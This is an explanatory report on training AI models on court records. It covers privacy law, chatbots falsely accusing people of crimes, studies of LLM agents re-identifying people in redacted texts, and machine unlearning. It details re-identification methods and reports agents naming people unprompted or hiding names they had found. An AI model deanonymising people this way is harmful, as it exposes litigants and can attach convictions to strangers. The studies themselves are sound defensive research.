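The third step is much easier to distinguish. Mosley considered whether Globe24h had a genuine business interest and whether the loss of privacy was in proportion to the benefit. An AI company has such an interest and doesn't charge people for removing their names. It can also reduce the loss of privacy by masking private people's names before training, or by stopping the finished model from answering questions about them, much as CanLII blocks search engines. CanLII held the same text as Globe24h and broke no law, so the ruling doesn't make every copy of a judgment unlawful.

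The ruling against Radulescu is also a weak precedent beyond its facts. He didn't take part, so nobody argued his side, and his conduct was bad enough that the judge didn't need to consider harder cases. In 2025 an Alberta judge took a different view of a similar provincial exception, in a case about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. He upheld the finding that Clearview's purpose was unreasonable, but held that the narrow exception for publicly available information violated freedom of expression because it left ordinary search engines needing consent too. A Canadian developer could make the same constitutional argument about training.

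### European law on training with public data

The GDPR protects personal data whether or not it is already public. A developer who trains on it needs a legal basis, and since consent is impractical, most rely on "legitimate interests" under Article 6. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published an opinion on AI models that set out how this works:

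1. The developer identifies a lawful and specific interest, such as building a conversational assistant.
2. The developer shows that using the personal data is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive way would do.
3. The developer weighs the interest against the rights of the people in the data, including what they could reasonably expect.

Public availability counts in the third step but doesn't decide the result. The board also wanted regulators to consider where the data came from and whether people knew it was online. It listed measures that could tip the balance in the developer's favour, such as leaving out websites on particularly sensitive subjects or publications that could expose people to abuse or physical harm. A filter based on disclosure rules would fit well among these measures. A developer who had removed asylum seekers' names because governments withhold them could present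 that to a regulator as a safeguard.

Article 10 of the GDPR allows the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences, including data in court records, only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. Unlike the rules on health, religion and other sensitive data, Article 10 has no exception for details that a person has "manifestly made public". A company that collects news stories about convictions therefore needs a law that permits it, even if every story is accurate and free to read.

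Applied literally, this would make search engines unlawful too. The EU's Court of Justice avoided that result in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019) by holding that a search engine's duties regarding such data arise when the person concerned asks for a link to be removed. In May 2025 a court in Cologne used similar reasoning about sensitive data when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. Search engines are not closely comparable to a training corpus that contains convictions, because people can find and complain about search results that mention them but can't check a corpus that the developer keeps secret.

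The EU is now rewriting part of this law. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their negotiating position on the data part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many companies already do this, but its legality is disputed, and the article would settle the question. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, so the law would still cover a litigant's name.

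The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan "digital expropriation" and says that it creates massive loopholes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also sees the Council as making data easier to use, often by weakening privacy. Nothing has changed yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that its political groups still disagreed widely. As KIberblick describes it, the new article concerns the legal basis under Article 6. Article 10 is a separate condition, so even if the new article passes, developers could still need specific authorisation to use data about convictions.

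### A British licence for computational analysis

The UK National Archives treats reading judgments and analysing them in bulk as different activities. When it opened its Find Case Law website in 2022, it let anyone read the judgments and reuse them under a general licence. That licence did not cover computational analysis, which includes searching the collection in bulk to extract information. People who wanted to do that had to apply for a second, free licence and explain their plans.

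This follows the advice of Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues to decide separately on access and reuse. They argue that unrestricted reuse of personal data conflicts with the basic privacy law principle that an organisation should say why it is collecting data and keep to that purpose. The application lets somebody ask about the purpose before the copying starts, whereas the Canadian judge could consider Radulescu's purpose only after people had been harmed.

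Under a licensing system, an official could turn down a researcher whose findings might embarrass the courts. Licensing also does little about the open web, where law firms, newspapers and campaign groups repost judgments and a developer can crawl those copies without applying for a licence.

### The court reporter described as a criminal

A model can also do harm that no disclosure rule was written to prevent. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had spent years reporting on trials around Tübingen. In 2024 he typed his name into Microsoft's Copilot, which described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on widowed people. Other people had committed the crimes, and he had written about their cases. Copilot also gave his address and phone number.

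In 2023, ChatGPT similarly generated a false claim that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. He had helped to expose the bribery. In both cases, accurate public text connected a man's name with a crime, and the program gave him the wrong role in it.

Nobody has established exactly how these errors arose. Copilot searches the web as it answers, so it may have muddled Bernklau's articles when it summarised them. If so, filtering its training data would have made no difference. Some false accusations have no such source. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who ChatGPT had said murdered two of his sons. The story was invented, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

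The courts' rules would not have protected Bernklau. They hide names whose disclosure could do harm, and a reporter's byline is normally harmless because human readers know that the reporter is not the person on trial. Redaction might make a model more likely to mistake the reporter for the defendant, since German newspapers usually withhold a defendant's full name and the reporter's may be the only full name in the article. Nobody appears to have tested this, but a developer who masks defendants' names in crime reports should probably mask the bylines too.

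### The case for using open records

The American answer to the objection starts from free speech. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter read the indictments at the courthouse and learned the name of a 17-year-old girl who had died after a rape. The station broadcast her name, although a Georgia law forbade publishing the names of rape victims, and her father sued. The Supreme Court held that a state may not punish the accurate publication of a name from court records open to the public. States that want to protect privacy must keep the information out of public records.

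Three months after the Medico decision, *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) went further. A sheriff's department had left a report naming a rape victim in its press room, where signs said that such names were not public. A trainee reporter copied it, and the newspaper printed the name against its own policy. A jury awarded the woman $100,000, but the Supreme Court reversed. The majority held that if a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish it for publishing that information only to serve a need of the highest order. The majority did not say that all true statements are protected.

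These cases make it difficult for an American government to penalise someone for repeating what a court has released, and developers would argue that training deserves similar protection. But the cases only limit what the state may punish, so a company is still free to remove a rape victim's name from its corpus, just as the *Florida Star* was free not to print one. Governments also keep some control over access. In *Los Angeles Police Department v. United Reporting* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to a California law that released arrested people's addresses for journalism or research but not for selling products, so an American court system could probably set up something like the British licence.

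The value of legal text is a better reply, because it explains why someone should train on these records, not just why they may. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Henderson and colleagues hoped that models trained on the Pile of Law could eventually improve access to justice. Restricting access to judgments would also favour companies that can afford to license them from commercial publishers. Obscurity never protected everyone equally either, since an employer or landlord with enough money could always pay someone to search the files.

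All of this supports training on the law in the records much more than training on the personal details. A model can help a worker understand a labour board's reasoning without A.T.'s name. Bailey and Burkell's argument that open justice depends mostly on readers seeing the reasoning applies to models as well. Some names are still needed, such as those of precedents and of officials whose conduct is at issue. Researchers who study whether courts favour particular litigants also need the parties' names, but they can get them from the records instead of a chatbot.

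Henderson and colleagues can also answer that they never treated publication as permission. Their main example, the federal rule on birth dates, covers even dates that are public elsewhere. Judges deciding whether to seal a document may consider how far the information has already spread, but other reasons for secrecy can outweigh that.

That answers part of the objection. US courts always redact only a short list of details, which includes neither convictions like those on a rap sheet nor employment disputes like A.T.'s. The courts have protected such facts mainly by making the records harder to reach, and redaction rules don't capture that protection. Developers could adopt the courts' access limits too. A developer who followed the limits on online access to Social Security appeals would leave an appeal file out of a corpus even if someone had copied it at the courthouse and posted it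 online.

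## Does redaction still hide people from a capable model?

A court that replaces a litigant's name with initials relies on most readers not trying to find out who the person is. Identifying a person in a redacted or pseudonymised text is called re-identification. It might take a human reader an hour of searching, and few have a reason to do it. A language model works much faster, may have learned about the case from newspaper reports in its training data, and can often search the web for missing details. Redaction that protects people from human readers may therefore fail against a language model.

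### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a name, phone number or home address, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a job, a town or a date, fits many people, but several of them together may fit only one. This invented judgment contains no direct identifier:

> The claimant, K., worked as a dentist in Altmoor. A tremor in her right hand forced her to sell her practice in 2017. Her insurance pays a pension if illness prevents her from doing her own job. The insurer refuses to pay because she could still teach.

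| What the reader knows | People who fit |
|---|---|
| An adult in Altmoor | 16,000 |
| A dentist | 14 |
| A woman | 6 |
| Sold her practice in 2017 | 1 |

Privacy researchers call data k-anonymous if at least k people fit each description. The British standard for health data sets k at 5, according to *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The judgment fails that standard only because it gives the year of the sale. Even without the year, if "K." is the claimant's real initial, it might be enough to pick her out of the six women. Anyone who identifies her also learns about her illness.

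Courts can't do this calculation for real judgments, because they don't know what a neighbour remembers or a local newspaper printed. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025) concludes that k is impossible to estimate for such texts. Researchers instead measure the risk by having people or programs try to identify someone.

### Law students and German decisions

In *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023) asked 54 law students to recover what courts had hidden in 50 real decisions. The students had up to 35 minutes for each decision and could use any free online source. The researchers had no access to the original texts, so they checked the students' confident answers against public sources.

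The decisions contained 484 hidden items, including people, companies, towns and courts. The students reported solving 184 of them (38%), and the researchers confirmed 120 of those solutions (25% of all items). Counting each student's chance at each item separately, the confirmed success rate was about 12% overall but about 8% for people's names.

Initials gave the least protection. Students solved about 23% of the items that courts had shortened to initials or otherwise cut down, compared with about 6% where the judge had written only "the claimant" or "the respondent" from the start. About half of the confirmed answers depended on another detail the court had left in, such as an athlete's placing at a particular tournament. Students most often cited news reports and people's own web pages.

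German and EU law treat a text as anonymous if identifying the people in it would take unreasonable effort. The average attempt to identify someone took 33 minutes and cost about €7 in pay. Deuber and colleagues argue that this effort was reasonable, so these decisions were not legally anonymous. They did not test a defence, but they recommend that courts stop using real initials, redact the same case consistently at every court level, and have a colleague try to identify the people in each decision before publication.

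The researchers chose the 50 decisions to cover many styles of redaction, so 25% is not an estimate for German judgments in general. Evert, who works on a project to anonymise German judgments automatically, also notes that the sample leaned towards higher courts. Evert's team chose ten district court verdicts for their many risky details and gave them to six people with the same time limit. The six people identified an insurance company and a city, but no individual. They also produced many wrong answers, such as a press report of a similar accident whose date was exactly one month off.

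The team also replaced the identifying details in 17 published verdicts, from more prominent cases known to be vulnerable to re-identification, with realistic invented ones. A few attacks still succeeded, mostly because the press had covered the case. An ordinary tenant in a rent dispute therefore seems much safer than a defendant whose trial made the news.

### Language models and Swiss rulings

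In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) ran a similar test, asking language models to identify people in 7,673 real redacted rulings from Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. The court checked the answers. The models had no web search, so they could use only the ruling and what they had learned in training. They identified one person.

That result is less reassuring than it looks. The models that made plausible guesses were small ones trained on Swiss news or law. The researchers tried GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, on only 50 rulings, and it kept answering that the person was not in the text. Those answers may have reflected privacy training more than a lack of knowledge.

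The researchers then took seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand from newspaper articles. They mixed those articles with about 1,000 unrelated ones, and a program searched the collection and passed the closest matches to GPT-4. The model identified five of the seven people, although it gave a full name only once. So even in 2023 the main obstacle was finding the right articles, and current models can search for those themselves.

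Nyffenegger and colleagues judged the risk minimal "for now" in the vast majority of cases. They did not compare defences. They urged courts to run similar tests regularly as models improve.

### Missing details in Strasbourg judgments

Two studies from 2025 used 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The court usually names applicants, so a team that included one of the studies' authors had masked the names and other identifying details by hand for a public test set. Because the masked details were known, the researchers could check every answer.

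In *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025), a program found background documents and a language model used them to restore each masked detail. Another program then ranked 127 names by how well they fitted the restored judgment. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), the same researchers used a reasoning model and combined its answers from several attempts.

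| Background documents | Details restored exactly, first study | Details restored exactly, later study | Right name in the top ten, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | Not tested | 32% |
| Legal summaries, reports and machine-written articles | 11% | 15% | 32% |
| The same, plus the original judgments | 66% | 57% | 61% |

The first study's figures are for the better of its two models when the original judgments were available. Ten random picks from the list would include the right name 8% of the time, so even a fully masked judgment contained some identifying clues. But choosing from 127 names is far easier than identifying someone among millions. The machine-written articles summarised the test cases themselves, so the middle row represents a situation in which every case had received some press coverage. The first study's headline figure of 80% is for Wikipedia biographies,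 with the original article available.

Access to the original judgments made the biggest difference. In the later study, the reasoning model restored about 7% of direct identifiers without them and 82% with them. Neither study tested a defence.

An attacker could plausibly have the unredacted text already, because a training corpus can easily contain both versions of a case, such as a US asylum decision that uses initials and the appeals court opinion that prints the full name. Deuber and colleagues found the same weakness in Germany, where one court had sometimes left in details that a lower or higher court had removed.

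### Twelve anonymisation tools

*RAT-Bench* tests tools that remove personal details from text. Krčo and colleagues built profiles from US census records, added invented names and contact details, and had GPT-4.1 write medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meeting transcripts around them. The benchmark uses no court text and no real people. After each tool had processed the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to infer the hidden details without searching the web.

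An attack succeeded if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough indirect ones that fewer than five other people in the United States would probably match them all. The researchers chose profiles with unusual combinations of details, so the success rates can be used to compare the tools on hard cases but not to estimate an average person's risk of being identified.

| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details stated in unusual forms | Details only implied |
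|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure (Microsoft's commercial service) | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a general redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, with the exact list of details to hide | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, with Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

In the best defence, one model rewrote the text while another kept trying to infer the details. It worked well only when the researchers told it which kinds of detail mattered. With Presidio's general list, it did worse than Presidio on stated details and only slightly better on implied ones. It also costs far more to run. This matters for anyone borrowing disclosure rules, because a court's redaction list is also general and consists mostly of direct identifiers. US Rule 5.2, for example, would not remove the dentist's job, her town or the year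 she sold her practice.

### Agents that search the web

An agent is a model that can use tools such as web search and decide what to do next. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested agents on 822 synthetic interviews about real people's working lives. The people had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to public pages about their work. A model wrote the interviews from those pages, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. The agents could run up to ten searches per interview, but the researchers blocked results from the forum.

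The five best set-ups, two of which used models with downloadable weights, correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. The models' confidence ratings also helped separate correct answers from wrong ones. In six of the strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the answers that the model marked as high confidence were correct.

With search turned off, three models also identified 15% to 28% of the people, so they must have used what they learned in training. This is the study's most important result for developers, because the contents of the training corpus affect what a model can recognise later.

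Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one set-up had already solved. Without any defence, the average success rate across 12 set-ups was 75%.

| Defence | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 62% |
| Removing passages that a trained model marked as risky | 35% |
| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the agent not to identify anyone | 22% |

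After redaction with Presidio, at least one set-up still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. The instruction had the lowest average success rate, but individual set-ups ranged from 0% to 58%, and an attacker running a downloaded model could leave it out. The instruction also did not stop agents from collecting the evidence. Of the answers that withheld a name, 37% came from agents that had already found it in their search results.

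These people were easy to identify because they had public profiles. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, and could verify matches for only 43 of them (3.4%). A typical litigant is probably more like those interviewees than like people who promote their work on Reddit. But a judgment often contains more dates and events than an interview about work, and a newspaper may have reported the same facts.

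An agent may also identify someone without being asked to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked records to individuals during ordinary tasks. A user who asks only for a summary of a redacted judgment could conceivably also receive a person's name.

Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right person appeared in the search results but the agent in *AgentDoxx* settled on someone else, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. If the redacted document were a criminal judgment, that mistake would attribute the conviction to a stranger.

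### What stronger redaction costs

The dentist's case depends on her job. Her policy pays if she can't do her own work, and a tremor prevents a dentist, but not necessarily a teacher, from working. If a filter removes "dentist", the judgment no longer explains why she should win. Deuber and colleagues give a similar example from medical malpractice, where the result may depend on whether a doctor is a specialist in a particular field.

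*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this trade-off on 53 real interview transcripts, selected because an agent had already identified the speaker. The study tested each method against three web-searching models and checked how much of the information useful to researchers it preserved.

| Method | Speakers still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
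|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| The team's rewriting method, adapted to each transcript | 0 to 7 | 69% to 76% |
| Replacing words at random, at the strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The rewriting method is the best defence here, but it loses about a quarter or more of the useful information. None of these studies measured the loss for judgments, which could be greater because a judgment may depend on a single fact, while an interview can lose a few details and still be worth reading.

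False details keep the text readable but can change how the law applies. Moving a date by a year could make a late claim look timely. Changing the dentist into a surgeon would work better, since both need steady hands, but the program would have to identify why the job matters. Other details can be changed without affecting the case. Evert points out that the make of a car, for instance, is usually irrelevant to who should pay for a broken fence.

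Developers can alter the text of a decision more freely than courts can, because a court has to publish an accurate account of what it decided, while a developer can train on an altered copy without changing the official version. Developers still need to mark the copy as altered, or a model could learn invented facts about a real case.

### When a pseudonymised text is personal data

The legal status of a redacted judgment in Europe depends on some of the same evidence, because the GDPR covers personal data but not anonymous text.

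The EU's Court of Justice considered the difference in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It collected their comments, replaced the names with random codes and passed some of the comments to an outside firm. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that only the SRB could link the codes back to people.

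The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told people about the transfer. A lower EU court annulled that decision in 2023. The Court of Justice then set aside the lower court's judgment, as its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), records. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) summarises three holdings:

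1. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
2. Pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the party that receives them.
3. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB could not rely on what the recipient was able to work out later.

Under the second holding, whether a file counts as personal data depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The same file can be personal data for the SRB but not for the firm. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that this regulation shares its definitions with the GDPR, so the ruling also matters for private companies.

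A developer might argue that a German judgment with the names removed is like the SRB's coded comments, because only the court holds the original file. This is plausible for a routine rent dispute that no newspaper covered. It is much weaker for a crime that made the news, since a developer that has crawled the web may hold the article that names the defendant. A large AI company also has better means of identifying people than the students who needed half an hour and €7.

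Whether redaction hides someone can also change over time. A court judgment that no one could reasonably have linked to a person in 2023 may be easy for a company with a good search agent to link today. The ruling gives developers a reason to test their redaction and keep the results, but it doesn't make every text without names safe to use.

### Copying the courts' redactions unchanged

The studies of real judgments suggest that careful redaction still hides most ordinary people whose cases drew no publicity. But none of them tested a current web-searching agent on judgments that courts had redacted themselves, and the *AgentDoxx* results suggest that re-identification rates would be higher for people with an online presence.

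Leaving a judgment out of the corpus would not prevent such an attack, because anyone can give the published text to an agent. But a model trained on both a redacted judgment and a news report that names the defendant might connect them without searching, and reveal details from the judgment when someone asks about that person by name. None of these studies tested that directly.

A developer can fix some weaknesses with little effort. Replacing initials with neutral labels removes the clue that helped the German students most. Matching docket numbers would reveal when two courts have published the same case, and the developer could then apply the more protective redaction to both versions. A developer could also have an agent attack a sample of the corpus before training, much as Deuber and colleagues want court staff to attack each other's work. Each successful attack would show which details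 to change, and the developer could limit the extra work by using the slower rewriting methods only on those cases.

US federal filings need particular care when the court has granted a pseudonym, because the rest of the document usually stays unchanged. To keep the fictional Maria Keller anonymous in her "Jane Doe" complaint, a developer would also have to mask most of the surrounding details, such as the warehouse, the date and her supervisor's name.

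## What happens when a record is sealed after a model has learned it?

A filter can only apply the rules in force on the day a developer runs it. A court may later seal a record, or replace a document because its redaction failed, but a model already trained on the text keeps whatever it learned. The developer can delete the record from the corpus before training the next model, but removing what the existing model learned from it is much harder.

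### Records that close automatically

Sealing a criminal record usually hides it from the public but lets courts and the police read it. Expungement usually erases the record, although states use the two words differently. In many cases, a person with a sealed record may legally deny that the case happened.

People have traditionally had to ask a court to seal or expunge a record, which takes time, money and legal knowledge. According to the Clean Slate Initiative's *Our Mission*, fewer than 10% of people get their records cleared within five years of becoming eligible. Clean slate laws make the state responsible for this work. Brookings' *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* explains that officials regularly scan statewide databases for records that qualify, typically those of people who have stayed crime-free for at least three years.

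Pennsylvania passed the first such law in 2018. By November 2026, 14 states and Washington, D.C. had laws that met the minimum standards of the Clean Slate Initiative, a campaign group, according to its *State Campaigns* page. The standards require automatic sealing of eligible arrest and misdemeanour records, and strongly recommend including at least one kind of felony. According to the group's *No One Should Be Defined By Their Record*, over 18 million people in those places are eligible for full or partial sealing. The group wants to raise that to 24 million by 2031.

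The laws vary a lot in what they cover. Missouri's, the newest, applies only to some convictions for possessing drugs or drug paraphernalia. According to the Clean Slate Initiative's *Governor Kehoe Signs Clean Slate Into Law*, the state may seal a misdemeanour one year after the case ends and a felony after three crime-free years. Agencies must start screening records in January 2027. Sealed records will no longer appear in public background checks, but courts, prosecutors and the police will keep access where state law allows.

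When people had to petition a court to seal a record, a developer could treat sealing after training as rare and wait for someone to complain. Automatic sealing makes it routine, much as Germany's timetable for convictions does, and people may not know when their records are sealed.

### One conviction from the court to the model

Owen Pruitt, an invented resident of Missouri, pleads guilty to possessing drugs and pays a fine. The table tracks the record of his conviction, assuming Missouri seals it soon after screening begins.

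| Date | Event | Where the public can find the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The court fines Pruitt for a misdemeanour | The court's website and a local news story |
| August 2025 | A crawler saves the news story and a page from a commercial docket site | Also on the docket site and in a web archive |
| January 2026 | A developer trains a chatbot on the archive | Also in the chatbot's answers, if the model learned it |
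| February 2027 | Missouri seals the record | Everywhere except the court's website |

An employer who orders a background check in March 2027 should not see the conviction, but one who asks the chatbot about Pruitt might.

The chance is small if only one news story mentioned the case. It may also depend on when the story appeared in training. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues trained six small models with sensitive text inserted at different stages, and found that a model can forget details that don't appear again later in training. They recommend placing sensitive data early. A developer could do that with court records, but it would help little if many other websites repeat the details of the case.

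### How CourtListener handles removals

CourtListener, a main source for the Pile of Law, gets frequent requests to take cases down. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs the site, last revised its *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy* in July 2026. Under the policy, anyone can ask it to hide a case from search engines, and it generally agrees. It adds an instruction to the page that tells search engines not to index it, but the case stays on the site and anyone can still find it by searching there.

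The site requires a court order to remove or change a document. If the order calls for expungement or redaction, staff generally replace names with initials or black boxes and add a note explaining the change. A commercial competitor, Docket Alarm, also hides some cases from search engines on request but refuses requests from lawyers who want to dissociate themselves from a case.

Staff instructions for CourtListener show how much checking a removal takes:

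1. The person asking sends a link to the item and a copy of the order.
2. Staff check that the order comes from the court that handled the case, because an order from a higher or lower court doesn't count.
3. If the item has disappeared from PACER, the federal courts' records system, staff treat that as proof that the court withdrew it. Disappearance from a state court's website proves nothing, because state courts often remove documents for other reasons.
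4. Staff use a special command that deletes the file, the text that software extracted from it, and the copy at the Internet Archive. Deleting only the database entry would leave the file and the archived copy in place.

The procedure works reasonably well for a lawyer who has just won a sealing order in federal court. It works badly for Pruitt because an automatic process may give him no individual order to send, and CourtListener's staff would not be alerted when his case disappeared from Missouri's website.

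Documents with failed redactions also reach the archive. Free Law Project explains that a filer may forget to mark a document as sealed, or discover after uploading it that a redaction didn't work. One common mistake is to draw a black box over words in a PDF without deleting them. The box hides the words from a reader, but a program that extracts text for a training corpus still copies them. If the filer later replaces the document, the corpus still contains those words.

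Free Law Project generally removes documents once it has confirmed that they were sealed, although it may refuse if an item has already had a lot of press attention. It can't look for them all itself, because PACER holds about two billion documents, a court can seal any of them at any time, and the only way to detect this is to check each one. The group would like to build an automatic system with the courts, but that hasn't happened.

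Courts sometimes try to make everyone who holds a copy of a sealed record remove it. In 2020 a federal court in New York ordered CourtListener to remove an entire case that had been public for years, and told Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo to drop it from their results. Carver (2020), in *Victory for Public Access to Court Documents*, reports that the court reversed itself and unsealed the case after Free Law Project and others objected on First Amendment grounds. In a later dispute, Meta asked a court to seal a filing and order members of the public to destroy their copies. According to *Attempt to Seal Court Filing*, Meta gave up the request soon after opponents submitted a brief. A developer who automatically deleted everything that any court sealed would therefore have deleted material that the public turned out to have a right to see.

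### An erasure request from Europe

The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Free Law Project received such a request through the company that registers its web address, and explained its refusal in *Responding to GDPR "Right to Erasure" Requests*. It argued that:

- EU law doesn't apply to a Californian organisation that collects American documents for an American audience.
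- Even if it did, the GDPR has exceptions for free expression and for archives kept in the public interest.
- Removing a name can damage a precedent such as *Miranda v. Arizona*, which requires the police to tell suspects their rights.
- A litigant who wants privacy should ask the original court for a seal or a pseudonym.

The last argument is fair to litigants who could have asked for protection at the time, but less fair to someone whose state decided to seal old convictions years after the case ended. The first argument would not help a company that sells a chatbot in Europe, just as being based in Romania did not put Globe24h beyond Canadian law.

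### Has the Pile of Law removed anything?

The Pile of Law leaves decisions about removing content to the original publisher. According to the *Dataset Card for Pile of Law*, a person who finds something particularly harmful should send a takedown request to the source and then tell the maintainers in the dataset's discussion forum. The maintainers will then remove the content. A more detailed procedure on the same page covers only copyright complaints.

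This keeps the maintainers from having to judge each request, and it fits their view that courts should set the rules. But a person needs a court order before the maintainers will act on CourtListener documents. The forum is also public, so someone who wants to hide a case has to draw attention to it there.

It is unclear whether the maintainers have ever removed a document this way. In April 2024, the forum on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the collection, showed five open discussions, none with a title that mentioned a removal. Someone may have requested one in a discussion that had already closed. According to the dataset card, the maintainers last matched the court opinions to CourtListener's on 31 December 2022. If they have made no changes since, the collection still contains any opinion that CourtListener has redacted or withdrawn in the past four years.

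A removal would also have to reach other people's copies. The maintainer of another legal corpus on Hugging Face, for instance, changed its loading program to include an update from the Pile of Law. People who had downloaded either collection to their own computers would not be told that a document had been removed.

### What developers can do to a finished model

The only certain remedy is to delete the record and retrain the model from scratch. Researchers treat this as the gold standard, but *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls it computationally prohibitive for modern language models. A developer could not retrain for each request. Google alone receives requests to remove an average of 47,000 web addresses a month from its search results, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). A developer can instead collect removals and apply them all when it trains its next model from scratch.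 Pruitt has to wait until then, and people who downloaded the old model can keep using it.

European regulators disagree about whether the right to erasure applies to the model itself. The Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities have argued that a language model stores statistical relationships between tokens, not personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* argues instead that developers should treat models as processing personal data unless they can reliably rule out re-identification. The second view is more convincing when a model can repeat a person's details, because its answer can harm that person however the model stores the information.

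Blocking is quicker. The developer runs a program that checks each answer before the user sees it and stops any that links Pruitt to a drug conviction. This leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't affect downloaded copies that people run without the program. It can also block accurate answers about another Owen Pruitt. And the developer has to keep a list of people with sealed convictions, which is the kind of list that sealing is supposed to prevent.

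### Unlearning

Unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. During training, software measures the model's error on a text, called the loss L, and changes the parameters θ in small steps that reduce it:

θ_new = θ − η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the size of the step. To unlearn a text, the developer changes the minus sign to a plus, so each step makes the text less probable. Without a limit, this would also damage the rest of the model, so many methods simultaneously train on text worth keeping.

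In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the Enron emails. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on the emails and some news articles. In one version of the test, they applied each method to a fifth of the details and tried to recover those details in three ways: by asking directly, by putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, and by briefly training the model on 50 examples before asking. The table shows the share they recovered. The last column gives the model's score on questions about the news, where higher is better.

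| Model | Asked directly | With samples in the prompt | After brief training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO (a more controlled form of gradient ascent) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO (teaches the model to prefer another answer) | 0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
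| RMU (disrupts the model's internal activity on the text) | 0% | 0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Even the model that never saw the emails reached 13% after the brief training, probably because many work addresses follow an easy-to-guess pattern. RMU came close to that figure, but the model became much worse at answering questions about the news. Gradient ascent kept the model useful and almost stopped direct leaks, but more than half of the details came back after the brief training. Chen and colleagues found that most methods mainly changed the model's last layers and left the information in earlier ones. Some methods made matters worse, including one that trained the model on randomly reassigned answers and raised direct leaks from 14.5% to 40.7%.

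The results were similar for birth dates and birthplaces of invented authors, which are closer to the facts in a court record. Gradient ascent cut correct direct answers from 42% to zero, but further training brought 26% back.

These were small models that had learned the details shortly before the test, so facts from a large model's original training may behave differently. The experiment still suggests that someone who only asks about Pruitt would probably get nothing after unlearning, but someone who can train the model further might recover the conviction. Those who can train it further include anyone who has downloaded the model and customers of companies that let users fine-tune their models.

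The study also found that the unlearning methods suppressed details the researchers had not selected almost as much as those they had. This spread was unrelated to who had emailed whom. With gradient ascent, it was strongest for details that had pushed the model's parameters in a similar direction during training as the selected details did (a correlation of 0.73). The spread is useful when removing a leaked phone number, because other people's numbers disappear too. But it could be a problem for sealed convictions, since removing Pruitt's case might also remove the conviction of a state governor.

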